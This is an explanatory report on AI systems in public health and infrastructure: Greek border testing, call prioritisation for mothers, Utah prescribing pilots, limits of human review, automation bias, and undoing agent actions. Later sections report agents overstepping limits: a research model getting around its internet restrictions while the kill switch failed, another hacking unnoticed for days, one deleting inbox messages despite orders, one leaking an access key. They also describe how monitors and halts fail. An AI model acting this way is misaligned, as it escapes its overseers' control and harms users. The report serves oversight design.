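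The effects of a public health measure take time to appear. Google's cooling system can measure the result of a change within five minutes, but someone infected today may feel well for days, and official statistics take longer still. In the 2021 *Nature* paper *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues compared infections among travellers arriving in Greece with the case numbers their home countries published. The most common delay in the published numbers was nine days. An AI system that relied on such figures and adjusted a measure daily could make nine changes before the effect of the first appeared in the data.

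A public health notice depends partly on trust. A chlorine pump works as well after a mistaken command as before it, but residents who have boiled their water twice for nothing may ignore a third notice, even if it is right. In a 2026 commentary reported in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that public health services are adopting AI tools without adequate vetting, and that vendors and agencies often play down the risk of false health information. They also warn that deepfakes of officials could weaken the trust that real warnings depend on.

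The law also gives particular people the power to order the strongest measures. In England, under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, a justice of the peace can order someone into quarantine when a local authority applies for it. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) must reassess a federal quarantine order within 72 hours of serving it. An AI agent could draft the application or the order, but an order has no legal force until someone with the power to issue it does so. Neither law provides for a device to issue a quarantine order by itself, the way a relay cuts off power to a district.

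Much of public health needs no such order, though. AI systems have moved furthest from advice to action in decisions such as which travellers to test and which patients to phone.

### Eva at the Greek border

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer COVID-19 tests than arrivals. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. In August and September it processed about 42,000 arrival forms a day, and staff tested about one in six arriving households.

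Eva used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its earlier choices. Each household submitted a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva sorted travellers into types, in practice by country and sometimes by region, and estimated each type's infection rate every day from the last 14 days of available results. The form also asked for age and gender, but Eva never used them to define a type.

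Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so a few results could be very misleading. If 1 of the first 10 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 10 per cent. Eva's method, called empirical Bayes, pulls an estimate based on few tests towards the rate among comparable travellers. It works roughly as if Eva had already seen some earlier tests at that rate. With 1,000 imaginary earlier tests, 2 of them positive, the estimate for the small country would be

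(1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.3 per cent

The more real tests come in, the less the imaginary ones matter.

Eva then divided each port's tests between types with high estimated rates, to catch infections, and types with uncertain rates, to learn more about them. If Eva had tested only the riskiest types, within days it would have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden outbreak. It also accounted for tests still at the laboratory, to avoid using more tests where the pending results might be enough. Results came back within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

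The travellers Eva selected for testing had to isolate until their results arrived, so some people isolated mainly because Eva had too little data about travellers like them. Bastani and colleagues had to explain to officials why testing these people was not a waste.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. Random testing, Greece's original plan, would have needed 85 per cent more tests to match it. In October the advantage fell to 1.36 times, because there were fewer arrivals and staff could test a larger share of them. In the peak season Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as choosing travellers by their countries' published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have.

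The people who built Eva also evaluated it, without a randomly tested control group. They estimated what random testing would have found by giving extra weight to results from travellers Eva had been unlikely to select. The method is standard, and the estimated gain at the peak is well outside its margin of error.

Bastani and colleagues describe Eva's choice of whom to test as "entirely algorithmic", so that choice was unsupervised, but people set the limits within which Eva acted. The General Secretariat of Public Health set the number of tests for each port and changed it during the summer. An expert committee allowed laboratories to pool samples from five people and rejected larger pools and rapid tests.

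Officials kept a second decision for themselves, which was whether to put a country on a "grey list" that required its travellers to test negative before they came. Listing a country cut travel from it by about 39 per cent. Eva suggested countries, and the COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided which to list. They listed ten. Eva could in theory have decided the listings with a fixed cut-off, but the officials wanted to be free to consider other factors. Bastani and colleagues estimate that listing countries early kept out infected travellers equal to 6.7 per cent of the number Eva identified at the border.

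Eva only advised on the grey list. The officials could reject its suggestions, but they had little to check them against. When Bastani and colleagues tried to identify high-risk countries from published statistics alone, the results were barely better than chance. They used Eva's estimates as the correct answers, so this finding assumes that Eva was right. The officials met the designers twice a week and had dashboards that showed how uncertain each estimate was. Without these, they might have had no practical way to question the advice, even though they had the legal power to decide.

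### Choosing which mothers to call

The Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, most of them very poor. About 22 per cent drop out within three months. Health workers can phone mothers to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more mothers than they can call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, an AI system that chose whom to call. ARMMAN used it from April 2022, and it had reached more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in 2025.

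Each week, SAHELI classes each mother as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. It uses her age, education, income and similar details to estimate how likely she is to move between these states with and without a call. In mathematics, this kind of problem is called a restless multi-armed bandit, "restless" because the mothers' states keep changing even if nobody calls them.

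Finding the best schedule for thousands of mothers is too hard to compute, so SAHELI uses a shortcut called the Whittle index. If the programme earned a reward for each week it left a mother alone, her index would be the smallest reward that made leaving her alone as good as calling her. For example, a call might raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 90 to 92 per cent, a second mother's from 20 to 50, and a third's from 5 to 7. The second mother should get the call because it would raise her chance the most, although the third is the most likely to stop listening. The index also counts the effects in later weeks. SAHELI ranks the mothers by index and picks as many as health workers have time to call.

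Verma and colleagues report three trials. The first ran for seven weeks with 23,003 mothers. Compared with no calls, calling mothers chosen by SAHELI's ranking reduced the loss of listeners by 32 per cent. Calling them in rotation reduced it by 5 per cent, which could easily have been chance. The direct comparison favoured the ranking over the rotation by 28 per cent, but this result is less certain. Its p-value was 0.098, so a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good, whereas researchers usually require a chance of no more than one in twenty.

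The second trial tested a new way of training SAHELI. The designers had originally trained it to predict the mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible. They trained the new version directly on how well its choice of calls would have worked. With 3,000 mothers in each group and 300 calls a week for six weeks, the new version reduced the loss of listeners by 31 per cent and the old one by 10 per cent.

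In the third trial, with 34,453 mothers, interviewers asked about health three months after the due date without knowing which mothers had received calls.

| Question | Score without a call | Score with a call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| Baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |

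Verma and colleagues call all three differences significant, but the result for iron misses the usual threshold. They also asked about other health topics, and a survey with more questions is more likely to show a few differences by chance. Only about half of the 3,024 mothers they phoned completed the interview.

The study compared mothers who got a call with similar mothers whom SAHELI would have picked but nobody called. It therefore tests whether calls help the mothers SAHELI picks, but not whether an experienced health worker would have made better picks.

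SAHELI does not fit neatly into any of the four modes. Each week the system sends its list of mothers to the health workers' phones without requiring anyone's approval, and the workers make the calls and decide what to say. On the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, this automates the decision about whom to call but leaves the action to people. A worker can respond if a mother on her list mentions a worrying symptom, but she can't respond to mothers who aren't on it. Those mothers still get the automated messages, which limits the harm from not being called.

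### Insulin pumps

Doctors and regulators have accepted software that doses one patient at a time without supervision. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, but too much can make them lose consciousness. In a closed-loop insulin pump, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, a program calculates the dose and the pump delivers it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system in 2016. It was a "hybrid" because the wearer still had to enter meals.

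Sue Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial with 168 people in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Those with a closed-loop system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61 to 71 per cent, while the control group stayed at 59 per cent.

Nobody approves the pump's individual doses. Doing so would mean waking repeatedly through the night, when the pump is most useful. The pump has a maximum dose, sounds an alarm when glucose is too low, and goes back to a preset rate if it loses the sensor signal. The wearer can also turn it off. Most of these pumps use conventional control methods, so engineers can test them much more thoroughly than a language model.

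Some of the reasons for accepting the pump don't carry over to a whole population. The wearer has agreed to use it, has been trained, and can see its effect on a screen within the hour. A faulty sensor harms one person, although a faulty software update could cause the same error for thousands. In the town with five water agents, the chlorine dose goes to all 100,000 residents, and none of them can turn it off for their own tap.

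### Prescriptions in Utah

In 2026, the US state of Utah began to let AI systems prescribe. Practising medicine there normally requires a licence, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a one-year pilot that the company Nolla Health began on 5 October. Adults with mild or moderate acne upload photos of their face and answer health questions. The AI system then chooses a cream or other skin treatment, but only from those approved in advance. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve see a clinician.

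The pilot reduces physician oversight as it grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out, which is approval mode. For about the next 500, the AI system issues each prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. Both later stages are unsupervised action, because physicians review prescriptions only after they go out.

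ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations. If that rate holds and each patient gets one prescription, physicians would disagree with up to 20 of the 500 prescriptions in the second stage, after patients had already received them. Disagreement needn't mean harm, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams, and a patient with irritated skin can stop using one. But the pilot's oversight is less independent than it could be, because Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing it, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, and the company writes the monthly reports that the state receives.

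Utah also can't suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

An earlier pilot covers drugs for which a mistake could be more serious. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been testing AI renewals of about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A doctor has already prescribed the drug, so the main risk is that the patient's health has changed since. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the drugs include psychiatric medications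 and birth control, and that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days.

In April, the state's medical licensing board, which normally governs prescribing, strongly recommended suspending this pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement too late. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that the pilot already included many guardrails and that the division wanted to involve the board more. The state included board members in planning the acne pilot.

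Both pilots involve individual patients who asked for help, so they are more medical care than public health. They still matter here because they are examples of a government changing who may legally act. A similar agreement could in principle cover a vaccination reminder or a boil-water notice.

### Monitoring outbreaks

AI systems mostly supply information when an intervention would affect a whole population, and none of the systems described here orders any action. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time to write a situation report on Ebola in Africa from a day to an hour. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, a 2025 study, used several language models together to turn the World Health Organization's written outbreak reports into structured data. *ARIES* (2026) comes closer to a collaboration of AI systems, because its coordinator sends sub-agents to search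 official sources and research papers for emerging threats.

In August 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, which found that AI can pull together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review, but that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. The research was exploratory, so it's better evidence about what today's tools need than about what later tools will need.

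An outbreak monitor can also influence a response without ordering one. If it misses a cluster of cases, no official will consider a quarantine there. If it reports the same cluster twice from two news sites, officials may act as if the outbreak were twice its actual size.

### Agents that nobody approved

The pilots in Utah had official permission, but many AI tools in health care apparently don't. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy at health organisations, in which 72 per cent said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The survey also found that 28 per cent of organisations used agents regularly and another 44 per cent were piloting or testing them.

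The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells digital security to hospitals, so it benefits when hospitals worry about unapproved agents. The 72 per cent figure also combines agents with other AI tools, so it could include a doctor who uses a chatbot to draft letters. It doesn't show that agents are changing treatment in most hospitals.

A small case from Ontario shows how such a tool can act without anyone deciding it should. In 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital couldn't have put the assistant in approval or veto mode, because it didn't know the assistant was there.

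### One system for many people, several for one

The cases come closest to unsupervised action when the choice is narrow and each person can lose little from a mistake.

| Case | Status | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eva, choosing whom to test | Used in 2020 | Unsupervised action within officials' test budgets |
| Eva, grey-listing countries | Used in 2020 | Advisory |
| SAHELI | Used from 2022 to 2025 | Automated choice, with calls by health workers |
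| Closed-loop insulin pumps | In use | Unsupervised action for one patient, with an off switch |
| Nolla, first 100 patients | Pilot | Approval |
| Nolla, later patients | Pilot | Unsupervised action with review afterwards |
| Outbreak monitoring | Research and early use | Advisory |

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented several AI agents running a population-level intervention unsupervised. Eva affected a whole country's borders, but it was a single learning system. Doctronic may use several agents, since HIT Consultant (2026) calls it a "multi-agent AI health platform", but it renews one patient's prescription at a time. The outbreak monitors use several agents or models to monitor a whole population, but people carry out the interventions.

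This gap in the record is fairly good evidence that AI agents are not issuing many formal orders, such as quarantine orders, because an order has to reach the person it binds, who can ask who issued it. It is much weaker evidence that they are not deciding who gets help first, because those decisions can go unnoticed by the people they affect. In the trial with 300 calls a week, for example, the mother ranked 301st would not have known that there was a list.

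## When does human review give real control?

In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, a physician has to approve every prescription before it goes out. She can stop a mistake only if she notices it. If she approves everything, her review delays the prescriptions without changing them.

Human review gives real control only if the reviewer has enough time to judge the action before it does harm, enough information to see what it will do, the competence to disagree with the AI system, and the authority to stop it. Strength in one doesn't make up for a lack of another. An experienced health officer with full legal power can't judge a boil-water notice in ten seconds, and a trainee who doesn't know what a reading of cloudy water means can't judge it even with an hour to think.

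Long before AI agents existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these conditions are hard to meet. She pointed out that companies automate a plant because the computer does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

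### The time test

The intervention window is the time between an AI action and harm that people can no longer prevent. Review can prevent the harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

Suppose the dosing agent in the town with five water agents sets the chlorine too low while bacteria are getting into the water. The water takes 90 minutes to flow from the treatment works to the first homes. During the day, the operator needs 15 minutes to notice the fault and 20 to confirm it and decide what to do. A crew then needs 30 minutes to close the valves to the eastern district. The whole response takes 65 minutes, which leaves 25 to spare. At night the crew is at home and takes another 45 minutes to arrive. The response then takes 110 minutes, so the water reaches the first homes 20 minutes before the valves close.

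The software is the same at noon and at midnight, so a test of the software alone can't establish whether people can stop it in time. Small changes in the surroundings can reverse the result:

| Situation | Detect | Decide | Act | Total | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 15 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 90 | Passes |
| Night, crew at home | 15 | 20 | 75 | 110 | 90 | Fails |
| Night, with a tank that holds the water 30 minutes longer | 15 | 20 | 75 | 110 | 120 | Passes |
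| Day, with a dirty probe that hides the fault for 30 minutes | 45 | 20 | 30 | 95 | 90 | Fails |
| Day, with an operator who has to catch up first | 15 | 35 to 50 | 30 | 80 to 95 | 90 | May fail |

The last row uses Bainbridge's observation that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has been doing other work while the agents run the plant starts without that feel and has to develop it in the limited time available to respond.

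Detection time is easy to underestimate because people start timing a fault only after they notice it. The Straits Times opinion article *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough* (2026) cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent went on hacking for days without company officials noticing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If detection takes days and there are only 90 minutes to intervene, a fast decision and a well-trained crew will come too late.

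Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for anyone to review the response. Bainbridge concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to such failures, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Load-shedding relays are one such response, and people review them in advance, when they choose the settings.

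### Forty agents and two reviewers

A reviewer who has time for one action may not have time for all of them. Suppose eight towns, each with five agents, share a control room, and each agent takes six consequential actions an hour. If a proper review takes three minutes, the work comes to

40 × 6 = 240 actions an hour

240 × 3 = 720 minutes, or 12 hours of review in every hour

The control room therefore needs 12 reviewers working without breaks at all times. That would take about 50 employees on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and sick leave. If the towns pay for two reviewers at a time, each action gets 30 seconds of review, which is enough to read an alert but not to call the laboratory or look at yesterday's readings.

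Hiring more people solves only part of the problem. Bainbridge cites studies which found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants have tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer of AI agents may face both far too many requests and almost none that should be refused.

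### How often people say yes

The best measurements of this come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

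Most of the requests people approve may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

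The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a waterworks operator. Anthropic also used the result to argue for an automated reviewer it had built. Still, a utility would need some reason to believe its own staff do much better on their fiftieth request of the night, and it could find out by inserting a few false requests.

Many users stop answering approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

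In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and possible consequences. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A user may have approved 40 requests in one afternoon because they were tired, and a system that then stops asking would treat those approvals as permanent permission.

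### What the reviewer can see

In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the request gave the user too little information to decide, because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. In the town, a screen that asks the operator to confirm "pump 3 to 62 per cent" would have the same fault, because she needs to know that the change will bring the chlorine in the eastern district to 1.6 milligrams per litre by four o'clock.

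*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that even a perfect description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the necessary information may lie outside the action. Closing one of the two valves that feed the eastern district is harmless, unless another agent closed the other valve ten minutes ago. Lowering the dose by 0.1 milligrams once is harmless too, but doing it for the eighth time in one night may not be. A reviewer of several agents therefore needs to see the combined state their actions have produced, and some of that information has to come from an instrument the agents don't control.

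Explanations from an AI system can make human review less reliable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one case this happened although the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and look less closely at other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it.

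In an early experiment described by Aviation Today (2000), the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded far less often than those who relied on their instruments alone. But *Automation*, a report on such a comparison, found that the aid modestly improved performance when it made no error. An aid that is rarely wrong may therefore be worth using, but the person watching it is a weak safeguard when it fails.

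Professionals are vulnerable to automation bias too. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how a supposed AI system influenced 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the details. The radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. An AI product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases would probably not stay in use for long, so the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of how much harm it does in hospitals.

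*Automation bias in action*, a newer study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a commercial AI tool and tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers without AI. At least six weeks later, they used the tool, which had missed those cancers, and found 39 per cent. They also spent less time looking at the images. When the tool wrongly flagged healthy cases, the readers cleared more of them than they had without AI. The study was a small pilot, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a problem that an AI system misses is more dangerous than a false alarm, because the reviewer has no AI finding to question.

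### The competence to disagree

Experience usually helps reviewers resist AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked one, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3 to 23.3 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 per cent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, had a similar result. Misleading estimates nearly halved beginners' accuracy on cancers, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging held steady.

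General training about AI seems to be a weaker protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received sound advice from a language model scored 84.9 per cent on written cases, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but faulty advice still lowered the physicians' scores.

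These results are awkward for a utility that automates, because operators gain experience by doing the work. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only monitored a process for years may now be inexperienced, and may make it oscillate when she takes over. Later generations of operators won't have the skills that the first monitors kept from manual control. Bainbridge suggested having operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The better the automation works, the more the utility may have to spend on training, because real faults will be too rare to learn from.

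### The authority to stop the action

A utility may give its operator the power to refuse an agent's command without building equipment that enforces the refusal. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. She had the right to command the agent, but nothing outside it enforced her commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action an agent carries out can differ from the one a person approved. The pump controller, not the agent, therefore has to hold a command until the operator approves it, and then carry out that exact command.

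Laws often grant the authority but assume the other conditions are met. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having a person rubber-stamp the decisions. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

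Green concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which Green considers mostly harmful. Green argues that these policies create a false sense of security and shift blame to the reviewer when something goes wrong.

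Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, where the reviewer rarely learns who was right. A judge who detains a defendant never sees what that person would have done if released. A water operator who overrides a dose can see the chlorine reading an hour later, so she has a better chance of learning when to trust the agents, unless she overrides them only once a year.

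### Checking a sample

If nobody can review 240 actions an hour, the control room could check a random 5 per cent of them afterwards, as Utah's physicians do with a weekly sample in the last stage of the acne pilot. That means 12 actions an hour, or 36 minutes of work for one person. Suppose ten actions are bad. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to check about 26 per cent of all actions, which would keep more than three people busy.

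The calculation also assumes that a reviewer recognises every bad action she sees. If she recognised only 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching at least one of the ten would fall to about 7 per cent. A reviewer who checks 12 actions an hour and spends three minutes on each should do better than someone who clicks through prompts, but she may still miss some bad actions.

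Sampling works best against faults that repeat. Once a fault has caused 59 bad actions, a 5 per cent sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal that the dosing agent has been setting the dose slightly too low for weeks, but it can't stop tonight's notice from going out.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of single requests but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. This suggests that people read a plan and think about it. Some of them may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

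In the control room, requiring approval for only one action in ten would cut requests from 240 an hour to 24. Two reviewers would have five minutes for each request instead of 30 seconds. The town could ask its operator to approve a dosing plan for the night, including the highest dose and the conditions for stopping, and interrupt her only if an agent's next action would fall outside the plan.

Somebody has to choose which one action in ten to review, and the choice can be wrong. If the reviewer's selection considers each action separately, closing the second valve may pass as routine because closing the first one did. Selecting by size has the same weakness, since eight small reductions in the dose can do as much harm as a large one. The selection should therefore depend on the expected state of the water after the action as well as on the action itself.

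### Reviewing rules instead of single actions

A rule can settle thousands of decisions in advance. At 240 actions an hour, the agents in the control room take more than 170,000 in a month. A week of careful work on the rules that govern them is far less work than reviewing every action, and reviewers can do it during the day, with experts present and records of past storms to test the rules on.

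Yan's experiment shows how human review can go wrong. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action and blocked about 60 per cent of those seven. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participants, who blocked 54 per cent. The third group, which wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, blocked only about 40 per cent.

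The rule-writers could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rules group, but it is a reason to be wary of rules that merely postpone the decision. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so a utility can't use its operators' confidence to measure how much control they have.

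Engineers at a utility will probably write better rules than people who spend 11 minutes on an online study, but their rules will still depend on what they expected when they wrote them. If they set the wrong cap on the chlorine dose, the same mistake will happen every time the cap applies, and no one will be reviewing individual doses any more.

Green recommends moving the review from individual reviewers to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win approval after public review. For the town, that evidence could include the time test at night and the number of requests per reviewer. Public review is too slow to correct a dose at 2:11, but it can prevent the town from relying on a reviewer who has no realistic chance of catching errors.

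### AI systems as monitors

As an alternative, companies most often offer another AI system. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they may have little or no control over.

Such a reviewer can be much better than a tired person. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had let through. It also did as well late in a session as at the start.

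The automated reviewer did less well on real mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its users wanted, it missed 17 per cent. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, which would mean about one false alarm an hour in a control room with 240 actions an hour. Anthropic writes that the system is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and advises users to check high-stakes changes themselves.

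AI systems can also direct a person's attention and leave the decision to her. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians judged six written cases with advice from a language model that was wrong in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate the model generally was, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method fails if the other models make the same error as the first, because the light is then green for a wrong answer.

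Automated monitoring also changes the work left to people. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval. The user then has to decide the cases that neither the agent nor its monitor could settle, after hours of not being needed. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony. A utility with a similar design should rehearse the hand-over at two in the morning, using the real call-out list, and time it.

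## Which interventions can be undone, and how is that built in?

Reviewers will miss some bad actions, however well a utility organises their work. How much harm those actions do then depends on whether people can stop the AI system, undo what it did and take back the task. These three abilities are easy to confuse, but people can have one without the others.

When the town's operator switches off a dosing agent that has set the chlorine too high, she stops the agent but doesn't remove the excess chlorine already in the water. A crew still has to flush the pipes, and somebody has to run the pump for the rest of the night.

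### A halt within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping AI jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how it works. Each request for more model output needs permission, and once a job is marked for stopping, the computers reject its next request. The delay occurs because the computers briefly store recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten it. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the computers reject all requests until it works again.

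The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a system decides to stop the job, and the halt can fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* describes how a research model got around its internet restrictions on 20 September 2026 and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt would have ended the run after about 19 minutes.

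Even that would not have taken back the messages the model had already sent. In another case TechSpot reports, an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access key in a public code repository. Stopping the model doesn't remove the key from the repository, and deleting it there doesn't remove any copies people have made. The researcher has to cancel the key, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse anything a stranger has already done with it.

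### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by how far they can be undone. Some actions only read information and leave nothing to undo. An action is reversible if another action exactly cancels it, as deleting a newly created file cancels its creation. It is compensable if nothing cancels it exactly but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. It is irreversible if no such remedy exists or the remedy would be too burdensome.

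| | Reversible | Compensable | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Changing a battery's output for a minute | Cutting off a district for an hour, then paying for spoiled food | A blackout that kills someone on a home ventilator |
| Water | Slowing a pump and speeding it up before the pressure falls | Over-chlorinating a pipe, then flushing it | Contaminated water that causes a fatal infection |
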